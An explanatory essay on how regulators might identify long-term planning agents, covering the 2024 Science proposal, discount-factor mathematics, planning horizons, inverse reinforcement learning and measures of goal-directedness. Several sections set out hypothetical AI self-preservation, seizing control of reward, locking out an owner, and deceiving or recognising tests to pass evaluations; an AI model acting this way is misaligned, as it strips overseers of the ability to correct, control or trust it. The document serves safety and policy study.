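# How to tell whether an AI system is a long-term planning agent: measures of planning horizon and goal-directedness for regulation and evaluation

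## What is a long-term planning agent, and why would a regulator need to recognise one?

A long-term planning agent is an AI system that produces plans and chooses between them by how well it expects each to serve a goal over a long period. The term comes from AI policy. In April 2024, three computer scientists (Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell) and two legal scholars (Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield) proposed in the *Science* paper *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability. The paper argues that a capable enough agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing would probably not reveal this beforehand.

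Somebody has to decide which systems a rule of that sort covers. There is no agreed way to measure whether a neural network plans, what goal it plans towards, or how far ahead it plans, whereas an inspector can weigh a lorry or measure the alcohol in a bottle.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company gives an AI system a small online shop and some starting money, and asks it to make as much profit as it can over a year. The system receives orders, stock counts and emails from suppliers. It can set prices, buy stock, answer customers and pay for advertising.

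*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Definitions of agency vary with the purposes people had in introducing them, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how goal-directed a system is, how intelligent it is, and what range of actions is open to it (its affordances). A shop system that can only suggest prices to a human owner has fewer affordances than one that holds the password to the bank account, even if both run the same program.

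In the shop example, the goal is the year's profit. A plan is a course of action meant to reach that goal, such as buying sunscreen in March while it is cheap, advertising in May and selling in June. A policy is the rule that determines what the system does next, given what it has observed. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) write a policy as a function that takes the whole history (every action, observation and reward) and returns a probability for each possible next action. For the shop, that might be a 70% chance of reordering sunscreen this morning and a 30% chance of waiting.

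A policy need not contain anything that looks like a plan. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, and they describe the network as doing a form of implicit planning. Either kind of system could order 200 bottles for the shop in March. One might write out six purchasing schedules, estimate the profit from each and choose the best. Another might place the same order directly, because training has shaped it to do so.

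How the policy comes about matters too. In reinforcement learning, the developer defines a number called the reward, say the day's profit, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward it can expect goes up. Later rewards usually count for less. The developer fixes a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. In Ebtekar and Cohen's notation, the value of a policy at time *t* is

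$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{s}\, r_{t+s}\right]$$

where *r* is the reward at each step, 𝔼 stands for the expected value, and the factor (1 − γ) only keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. With γ at 0.99 per day, a pound of profit a month away counts for about 74 pence today.

Imitation learning uses no reward. The developer collects records of what human shopkeepers did and trains the policy to do the same. The system buys sunscreen in March because the shopkeepers did, so any foresight in the purchase came from them.

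A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since people wrote most of the text, this is imitation learning on a very large scale. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning afterwards. On its own, a language model only produces text. To run a shop, it needs a scaffold, which is surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold gives the model each morning's figures, stores its notes and carries out the orders it writes. Russell said in a statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer that many laboratories were experimenting with agents that have language models as components. The idea of an AI agent is much older than language models, but Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, attribute the recent excitement about general-purpose agents to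 progress in language models.

The last term is inference-time computation, the computation a trained system does while working on a problem. A model running a shop uses far more of it when it writes ten pages of reasoning about a supplier before ordering than when it answers straight away. The extra computation can let it compare more alternatives with no change to the underlying network.

### The 2024 definition, clause by clause

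In the Center for AI Policy's podcast interview *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), the host read out the proposal's definition of a long-term planning agent, and Cohen built on it. Such an agent is "an algorithm designed to produce plans", and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the preferred plan to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen's central example is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon. To apply the definition to the shop system, a regulator would have to find evidence for each part.

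The words **"designed to"** concern where the system came from, so the evidence would be design documents, source code and the training objective. If the developer wrote a module that generates purchasing schedules and scores them, the system was clearly designed to plan. It is much less clear if the developer only trained a network on profit, and the network learned to plan because planning is profitable. One could argue that the training process was the design and selected for the results that planning achieves, or that nobody designed the system to plan. The wording permits both readings, and which one is chosen matters a great deal for systems built from neural networks.

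A **preference** is a comparison between alternatives. An explicit planner records it as a score for each option. A network that outputs a single course of action provides no such scores, so the inspector has to infer the preference by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the action changes. For example, the inspector could tell the shop system that forecasters expect a cold, wet summer. If it still buys the sunscreen, it may have been following the calendar.

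**"Expects"** means that the system must predict consequences and choose based on that prediction. This excludes a vending machine, which may earn money for ten years without predicting anything. Evidence of expectation would be a choice that follows the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. For example, an inspector could give the system a false forecast and see whether its purchases change to match. Without such evidence, the inspector would have to find the prediction inside the network.

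The phrase "a given goal" might mean a goal that somebody gave the system, in which case the instruction or the reward function is the evidence. It might also mean any goal, held fixed in order to compare plans. The goal a system was given can differ from the one it pursues. Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was usually at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level, so an inspector who relied on the reward function would have recorded the wrong goal.

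The definition refers to "a long time horizon" but doesn't give a number of days or steps. It would be evidence of a long horizon if distant consequences changed a system's present choices. For example, a shop system that accepts a loss in March to make a gain in June is planning at least three months ahead. Running for a year isn't evidence of a long horizon, because a system that maximises only each day's takings can also run for a year.

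Cohen says in the Center for AI Policy interview that a bad outcome does not follow directly from the definition of a long-term planning agent, and that some of these agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". He claims that nobody yet understands how to make the capable ones safe.

### Why a long horizon gives an agent reason to resist control

The argument for that claim starts from reinforcement learning, in which the shop's owner uses reward to tell the system that things are going well. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from such rewards. Everything the agent observes fits two hypotheses. The goal could be a well-run shop, or it could be the arrival of the reward signal, since the signal has arrived every time the owner was satisfied. No observation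 can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that takes it seriously has an incentive to take control of the signal.

In the interview, Cohen lists five conditions that must hold for this to end badly. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do. It must act rationally under uncertainty and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward would benefit it. Experimenting with its own inputs must not have extremely large drawbacks. And there must be some way of taking over the infrastructure it depends on that it can expect to succeed.

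The owner can also withhold the reward or switch the system off. For an agent that maximises reward, this power puts all its future reward at risk, and the expected loss grows with the period over which the agent counts reward. In an invented example, the shop system receives one unit of reward a day, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that the owner cuts off the reward for good, and future reward is not discounted. The expected loss is about 0.03 units over a week and about 59 units out of 365 over a year. If locking the owner out took time and effort that reduced the system's reward by one unit, it would leave a system that plans a week ahead worse off but a system that plans a year ahead much better off.

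In Cohen's account, the incentive continues even after the owner is locked out, because the chance of interruption never falls to zero and the agent can always reduce it further by spending more energy. His short version of the argument is that very advanced reinforcement learners will be extremely competent at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. He admits that this version is not quite careful enough, but thinks the longer argument supports it.

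The *Science* article extends the incentive to long-term planning agents in general, with or without a reward signal, because an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays in operation. A system whose goal is to sell sunscreen, for example, can't sell any after it has been deleted. Bengio and colleagues class self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving nearly any other goal. They stress that their scenarios don't require a malicious AI, only one that is trying to achieve its goals.

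The 2022 analysis concerns a formal, idealised agent, so its conclusion applies only to agents that meet its assumptions. Cohen himself says that it makes no statement about which agents people are likely to build. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent would consider seizing control of its own reward. Many people, for example, would decline to enter a machine that fed them whatever experiences they liked. Cohen grants this, and says that we understand the brain too poorly to know why. He expects capable reinforcement learners to be different, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from will tend to collect more of it. That is a reasonable prediction about a good optimiser, but whether current training methods produce such optimisers is a separate, empirical question.

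One of Cohen's own designs, Boxed Myopic AI, shows how much an agent's planning horizon affects its incentives. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent operates in episodes. It pursues only reward within the current episode, and pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode. Such an agent might accurately predict how its actions affect the rest of the world, but it would have no incentive to influence it, because every consequence outside the room comes too late to count. The box makes the agent less convenient to use. It could advise the shop's owner, for example, but could not haggle with suppliers all day. The design shows that two equally intelligent agents can have opposite incentives because only one of them pursues reward beyond the current episode, which is the best reason for a regulator to consider planning horizons as well as capability.

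### Why the authors distrust tests

The obvious way to deal with most dangerous products is to test them before sale. For a long-term planning agent, the test would need to show whether the system would escape human control if it had a real opportunity. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes the difficulty of learning this without giving the system that opportunity. If the system takes it, the test itself causes the loss of control.

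The opportunity therefore has to be fake. For example, the owner could build a mock shop with a dummy bank account and leave the administrator's password where the system will find it. A system that uses the password to lock the owner out has shown that it is willing to take control from its owner. A system that leaves the password alone may be trustworthy, but it may also have noticed that no customer in this shop ever returns anything, concluded that it is in a test, and worked out that only systems that pass get deployed. The record looks the same in both cases, so passing is informative only about systems that cannot tell they are being tested.

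Cohen concludes that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the technique works on the most advanced agents of the day, and none of them would have any bearing on agents that recognise when they are being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) mentions both test recognition and a simpler way for tests to fail, in which an agent behaves harmlessly until a set date, by which time it is already in use. Bengio and colleagues think that studying the internals of neural networks may detect deception but cannot certify its absence, and they warn that weeding out the deceptive systems one can detect may favour those that hide it better.

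The argument applies only to agents capable enough both to recognise a test and to do serious harm if the test gives them a real opportunity. For weaker systems, tests are safe and informative. In 2024 the five authors held that no existing system was dangerous in this way, and Cohen described the chatbots of the time as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues still judged that frontier systems could plan effectively only a fairly small number of steps ahead, but they added that much research was going into extending that horizon.

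### The proposal

If tests cannot show that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent (LTPA) is safe, Cohen and colleagues argue, nobody should build one until some other assurance of safety exists. Their core proposal is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also want mandatory reporting, so that a regulator can learn of such a system while developers are still building it.

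In the interview, Cohen proposes that legislators write the definition into law, choose easily measured proxies for capability, and prohibit development above a threshold. His example of a proxy is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training, which he calls crude. He does not settle on a threshold, mentioning first 10 to the power of "20 something" operations and then perhaps "30 something", depending on the next few years. Systems that purely imitate humans would be exempt, because he believes that they will not turn their abilities to radically superhuman ends, however good the imitation. (He is more cautious about imitation in his 2025 paper with Bengio and others.) To limit development abroad, a government could restrict access to hardware or negotiate treaties with verification. The prohibition would loosen as the science improved.

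He concedes that the rule would stop some harmless systems. He is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary, and thinks it is too dangerous to wait until someone does. If one accepts the argument about control, the tradeoff is defensible, because regulators can later release a harmless system they stopped by mistake but cannot recall one that has escaped. The tradeoff gets worse as the rule stops more harmless systems, and a rule that covered every program that manages stock a year ahead would not last long.

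The ban applies only to systems that are both long-term planning agents and sufficiently capable. Cohen's proxies deal mostly with capability. When the interviewer asked how best to draw a boundary around long-term planning agents, he answered with a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the resources and training regime needed to produce them. Apart from the exemption for imitators, this provides no separate measure of whether a system is a long-term planning agent.

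### What an operational definition would have to do

The planning condition lacks an operational definition, which would state the observation or measurement we use to decide whether a system meets the condition. For example, a limit on blood alcohol concentration is an operational definition of "too drunk to drive", and a police officer with a meter can apply it at the roadside.

First, a measure must distinguish between cases that the law is meant to treat differently. Suppose one version of the shop system follows a fixed calendar, another imitates shopkeepers, and a third works out what will raise profit over the year and acts on it. In an ordinary year, all three might place identical orders. A measure that gives the same result for all three is no use for this purpose, however precise it is.

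An outsider must also be able to check it. The developer has the code, the training records and a commercial interest in the answer, but a regulator may have only some documents and the ability to send the system inputs. Two inspectors who examine the same system should also reach the same result.

Developers could also game a limit on planning horizon. A developer could split a year-long plan into 365 one-day jobs, each with its own short-term objective, and have the scaffold pass notes from one day to the next. Each job would formally comply with the limit, but the system would still follow the year-long plan through the notes. If the argument about testing is right, a capable agent might also notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Breath tests don't have this problem, because a driver's blood alcohol level doesn't change in response to being measured.

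*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) envisages enforceable ceilings on "agency levels", similar to emission standards or thresholds for nuclear material. The comparison captures the ambition, but agency lacks the units and instruments that manufacturers and inspectors both accept for emissions and fissile material.

Four kinds of evidence might supply something similar for planning. The first is behaviour. An inspector can change the forecast, the prices or the apparent level of supervision, and record how the system's choices shift. The second is the length of the tasks the system completes, measured in the hours a skilled human would need for them. The third is how the system was built and trained, which an inspector can study through the code, the reward function, the discount factor and the data. The fourth is the network's internals. Researchers with access to the network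 can examine them while the system decides on the March order, and look for signs that it represents June.

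## What does it mean for a planning horizon to be long?

"Planning horizon" can mean at least five different things, and a system can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another. The shop system from the last section could have a long horizon in all five senses.

An AI system's *objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count towards its goal. If the goal is the year's profit, the objective horizon is one year. Its *look-ahead* is how many steps into the future it computes before it acts, for example by simulating the next 14 days of sales. "Planning horizon" can also mean how far ahead the system's written plan extends, if it writes one, or how long the system runs without human intervention. Some proposals would cap the latter. The *task time horizon* is based on how long a skilled person would need to do the same work.

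A system's planning horizon is different from how many steps it searches, how long it runs, or how long its task would take a person. A chess engine may search many moves ahead, but its objective covers only the current game, so it would never lose one game to make its opponent careless in the next. A thermostat can run unattended for ten years while only comparing the current temperature with a setting. Translating a long novel might take a person a year, but a program could translate it one page at a time without planning for later chapters.

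These quantities differ in OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that plays the video game Dota 2. According to OpenAI (2018), the networks use no search, so they have no explicit look-ahead, but their training objective gave substantial weight to rewards several minutes away. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) adds that the system played hour-long games although its training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. An inspector could truthfully report a horizon of zero, two seconds, several minutes or an hour, depending on which quantity they measured.

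The argument for restricting long-term planning agents depends mainly on the objective horizon, which Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI shortens. The other four quantities are evidence about what a system can do, and sometimes weak evidence about its goal.

### Long plans and long-term goals

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a ten-year plan for a shop. The developer trained the model on ratings that people gave each answer right after reading it. The plan covers ten years, but nothing that happens to the shop in those years affects the training. If the model pursues high ratings, its objective horizon is a single answer.

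The case is harder to classify if the raters judge plans by how well they expect the plans to work. Training then favours plans with good predicted consequences ten years away. One could still call the goal short-term, because the model gets the same rating whether or not anyone follows the plan, or one could call the model close to a long-term planner, since what it writes depends on a forecast of the distant future.

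I think the difference between writing a long-term plan and pursuing a long-term goal matters most when the model can act as well as write. A model that pursues only the rating of its current answer has no reason to spend this month gathering power for use next year. It might seize control of the rating process, though, if it got the chance before the answer was finished. If the model is asked to write a plan for a shop, and taking power from people would make the shop more profitable, an accurate enough planner might include that in the plan for somebody else to carry out.

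The 2024 definition of a long-term planning agent, read literally, describes the plan-writer quite well, though the argument about resisting control applies to it only indirectly. OpenAI Five is the opposite case, since it writes no plan but was trained with rewards for results that came minutes after its actions.

### The mathematics of discounting

In theory, the objective horizon has an exact definition in reinforcement learning. The training objective is the discounted sum of rewards described in the last section, in which a reward *k* steps away is weighted by γ<sup>*k*</sup>.

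Two numbers summarise how quickly the weights shrink. The *effective horizon* is the sum of all the weights, and the *half-life* is the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as it would now:

$$\text{effective horizon} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the half-life is about 69 steps, but rewards beyond these points still count. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and a reward of 200 at step 500 counts for slightly more than a reward of 1 now. Only the end of the episode removes later rewards altogether. Some developers set γ to 1 and stop the episode after a fixed number of steps. The formula then gives an infinite horizon, but the real horizon is the length of the episode, so an inspector needs to know both γ and the episode length.

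A step also has no fixed duration. 100 steps last 10 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 100 days for one that acts once a day. The table compares two invented shop systems and an invented fast controller with OpenAI Five, whose discount factor comes from *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*.

| System | One step | γ | Effective horizon in steps | Effective horizon in time |
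|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller | 0.1 seconds | 0.99 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| OpenAI Five | 0.133 seconds | 0.99984 | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Shop, daily decisions | 1 day | 0.99 | 100 | 100 days |
| Shop, monthly decisions | 1 month | 0.9 | 10 | 10 months |

A rule that applied above 1,000 steps would cover the video game player and miss both shops. A developer could also move a system across the threshold without changing its preferences. If the daily shop started making decisions every hour, it would need a γ of about 0.9996 to value next month as it did before, and its effective horizon would go from 100 steps to about 2,400. A threshold therefore has to be in units of time. But for a language model in a scaffold, it is unclear how to convert steps into time, because a step might be a word fragment, a message or a tool call, and a tool call can take a millisecond or a day.

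A rule that states a planning horizon in units of time still has to name the formula, because different formulas give different horizons for the same discount factor, γ. While training its Dota 2 system, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it reported as an increase in half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper on the finished system, uses the effective horizon instead, which is more than seven minutes when γ is 0.9997.

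Changing γ can change what a system does. In an experiment reported in the 2019 paper, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at longer horizons. Its win rate against the original agent rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. OpenAI concluded that training could produce actions that pay off that much later. The result is reasonable evidence that the longer objective had an effect, but it doesn't show how the network came to win more often.

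In any environment with finitely many states and actions, raising the discount factor γ eventually stops changing the optimal policy. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) describes the threshold above which this happens, called the *Blackwell discount factor*. Two ideal agents with discount factors above it would behave identically in that environment, so an inspector watching them there could not tell an agent with an effective horizon of a month from one with an effective horizon of a century.

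### Why a system may plan less far ahead than people judge it

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a system with a long-term goal should not necessarily plan as far ahead as it can if it has learned its model of the world from limited data. The paper distinguishes the *evaluation horizon*, over which people judge the results, from the *planning horizon*, which is a setting in the planning algorithm. Each has its own discount factor.

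One experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two possible actions, and fixed the evaluation discount factor at 0.99. The planner received between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour, estimated how the environment worked, and computed the best policy for its estimate. That policy was then scored in the real environment. On average, the planning discount factor that gave the best results was well below 0.99, and it rose as the planner got more data.

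The reason is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample. With a discount factor (γ) of zero, only the immediate reward matters, and exactly one policy can be optimal (barring ties), however the environment works. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on how the environment works. With 10 states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and the paper's theorem implies that at least 256 of them can be optimal at a high enough γ. A planner that chooses among so many policies from little data is likely to choose one that works well only in its inaccurate model.

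Jiang and colleagues put a bound on the resulting loss:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here γ_eval is the evaluation discount factor, γ is the planning discount factor, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The planner has *n* observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The left term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when the two discount factors are equal. The right term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so an intermediate planning horizon is usually best.

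The same thing happens with search depth. Jiang and colleagues gave a search algorithm an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated runs, in a game whose episodes last hundreds of steps. An intermediate depth always did best, and the best depth grew as they raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 100,000. *HaM-World* (2026) similarly reports that a planner with a learned model worked best on four control tasks when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual setting of 6. Such a planner loses little by looking only a few steps ahead, because it observes the real situation after every step and plans again.

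In some cases, a short look-ahead works as well as an unlimited one. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of scheduling for energy storage, defines a *forecast horizon* as a look-ahead long enough that no price beyond it could change the decisions due now. If a battery will be empty by tomorrow evening whatever happens to prices afterwards, next week's prices don't affect tonight's charging, so an operator who looks ahead only to tomorrow evening makes the same choice tonight as one who looks ahead indefinitely.

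A short planning horizon in a system's code is poor evidence that the system has a short-term goal. For example, a shop's planning system might re-plan every morning for the next two weeks because its sales forecasts are unreliable beyond that, while its developer selects the system based on its profit over a year.

### A different "effective horizon"

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) also uses the phrase "effective horizon", but for a property of the environment. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to evaluate the remaining steps. It does not depend on how much the agent discounts the future.

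They define it through a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. The effective horizon combines the two costs:

$$H = \min_k\left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where *A* is the number of actions available and *m_k* is the number of continuations needed to find the optimal policy at least half the time.

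Suppose the shop has to decide in March whether to buy sunscreen. GORP could repeatedly simulate buying it and then acting at random until December, and compare the results with simulations of not buying it. If buying earns more on average, GORP buys, even though it has searched only one step ahead and the profit arrives in June. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the effective horizon can stay short even when all the reward comes at the end of the episode. It is long when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, because random play then almost never finds that sequence.

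The effective horizon was tested on 155 environments, mostly taken from video games. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could play optimally by always picking the action that did best when followed by random play. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2. A worst-case calculation suggests that learning to play those 50 steps could take about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but two standard training methods needed fewer than 1.5 million. In the 95 environments where the training method PPO found the optimal policy, estimates based on the effective horizon tracked PPO's training time more closely than four earlier kinds of estimate did (a rank correlation of 0.81, against 0.69 for the next best).

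All 155 environments are deterministic, and calculating the measure exactly requires a complete table of how the environment behaves, which nobody has for a real shop. Even so, the result suggests that a system can reliably reach a goal 50 steps away without looking 50 steps ahead, because in many environments a good first move leads to better results on average, whatever moves follow.

"Effective horizon" has other uses. Lefebvre and Durand use it for 1/(1 − γ) at the Blackwell discount factor, and some researchers use it for the discount factor that an algorithm adopts while learning. A statute that used the phrase without a formula would likely lead to litigation over its meaning.

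### One behaviour, many goals and horizons

An inspector who has no access to the training objective may struggle to infer the planning horizon from behaviour. The goal is usually unknown too, and different combinations of goal and horizon can explain the same behaviour.

Suppose the shop system holds a stock of sunscreen in March. It can sell all of it to a wholesaler today for a profit of £100, or keep it for 90 days and make £150. The table shows how three invented agents would value the two options.

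| Goal | γ per day | Effective horizon | Sell today | Hold until June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.999 | 1,000 days | £100 | £137 |
| Profit | 0.9 | 10 days | £100 | £0.01 |
| Profit, plus £12 for each day with full shelves | 0.9 | 10 days | £100 | £120 |

The patient agent that wants profit and the impatient agent that likes full shelves both hold the stock, so their records are identical. But the patient agent has a reason to make sure it is still running the shop in June, while the impatient one places almost no value on what happens then.

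This is a general problem. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every combination of reward and discount factor that fits a given policy. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour.) In slightly simplified notation, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - \zeta(s,a)$$

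where *s′* is the next state, V assigns any number at all to each state, and ζ is zero for actions the agent takes and any non-negative penalty for those it doesn't. Whatever γ the inspector picks, the formula produces rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. The simplest has V at zero everywhere and a penalty of 1 for doing anything else, so that the agent just likes doing what it does. Jiang and colleagues make much the same point in a parenthesis, where they note that if the reward may vary, every policy could be optimal at every γ.

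More varied observations narrow the possibilities. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for a common class of slightly random policies, the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the shop example, the inspector could announce that the shop will close for good in May. The patient agent would then sell to the wholesaler, while the one that likes full shelves would keep the stock. But the proof assumes that the discount factors are known, and they are part of what the inspector wants to find out.

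In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption. They studied several demonstrators who share one reward function but discount the future differently, and tried to infer the reward and all the discount factors together. With two demonstrators in their simplest test problem, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour exactly. About 40% of those rewards did badly when transferred to new tasks. With three demonstrators, in all three of their test problems, only the true discount factors had a reward that fitted everyone's behaviour. Each extra demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns, so with enough demonstrators, wrong answers no longer fit the data.

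That is encouraging, but the conditions are demanding. The test problems are tiny, the inference uses full knowledge of how each environment works, and the demonstrators have to share a goal. A developer could meet the last condition by training three copies of a system on one reward with different discount factors, but the developer would then already know the discount factors it was trying to infer. An outside inspector typically has only one system, not several that share a goal. One of Yao and colleagues' two methods also recovered only the order of the discount factors, which shows which demonstrator was more patient but not by how much.

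Fitting a discount factor to a short record of behavior may also bias the estimate. Xu and colleagues recommend learning the reward and the horizon together, and find that with little data, a horizon shorter than the true one often reproduces the demonstrator's behavior better. This is useful for imitation, but an inspector who relies on the best-fitting horizon could mistake a patient system for an impatient one.

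The effective horizon and the half-life both assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier formal results on recovering rewards share this assumption, although some algorithms allow for hyperbolic discounting. Under a hyperbolic rule, the weight on a reward after a delay of *t* might be 1/(1 + *ct*), where *c* is a positive constant. The sum of these weights is infinite, so the agent has no finite effective horizon. Each halving of the weight also takes longer than the one before, so the agent has no single half-life.

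An inspector can still estimate the horizon by assuming a goal. Tests that elicit a system's time preferences do roughly this. If the shop system's only goal is profit and it discounts at a constant rate, its decision to hold the sunscreen implies a γ above 0.9955 per day, or an effective horizon of at least 222 days. If its goal also includes keeping the shelves full, the same decision is compatible with a horizon of 10 days.

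## Can goal-directedness be measured as a number?

An AI system that runs a shop and keeps its sunscreen until June may be aiming for higher profits later, or it may just be aiming to keep the shelves full. Before trying to work out which, an inspector could try to establish to what extent the system pursues any goal at all. Computer scientists have proposed several formal measures of this, most of which build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

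Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from the laws of physics and how the thing is made. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018), by attributing beliefs and desires to it and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires, given those beliefs. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour.

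The intentional stance is of little use for a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The stance is much more useful for the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through possible moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

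### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They define a *device* as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* as something that mostly takes the best action for some goal. An observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each list, averaged over its members. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

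$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agents})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agents})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{devices})}$$

The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on the list headed for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. Each device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the square ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

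When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds favoured an agent by about 98,000 to one. This less efficient run scored higher because it was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident, so it provided more evidence. The number therefore measures confidence that the triangle is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal.

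The answer also depends on what the observer puts on the lists. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who listed only agents with fixed goals would have called it a device. Once Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally switch goals, the observer strongly favoured the agent explanation. In another run, the observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the only goals on the list were balloons, so the observer never considered an agent whose goal was to stay near walls.

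### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the method of Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does. It may therefore classify a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent, because the rock reduces the flow as well as any agent could. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

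Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse's best choice is to head right. If an experimenter changed the ice so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, and gave it enough tries to learn this, a mouse that wanted cheese would start heading left. It would also change direction if the experimenter usually put the cheese on the left.

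A further test separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cared about cheese would stop adapting to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese and no longer affected whether it ate. If its movements affected whether it ate again, it would still respond to changes in where the cheese was. Kenton and colleagues build these comparisons into an algorithm that changes one feature of the situation at a time, holds the others fixed, and labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither.

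In the sunscreen case, an inspector could apply this by breaking the link between stock and profit. For example, the owner could pay the system the same amount whether or not it had anything to sell. If the system learned about the change and still kept the shelves full, that would suggest it valued full shelves for their own sake.

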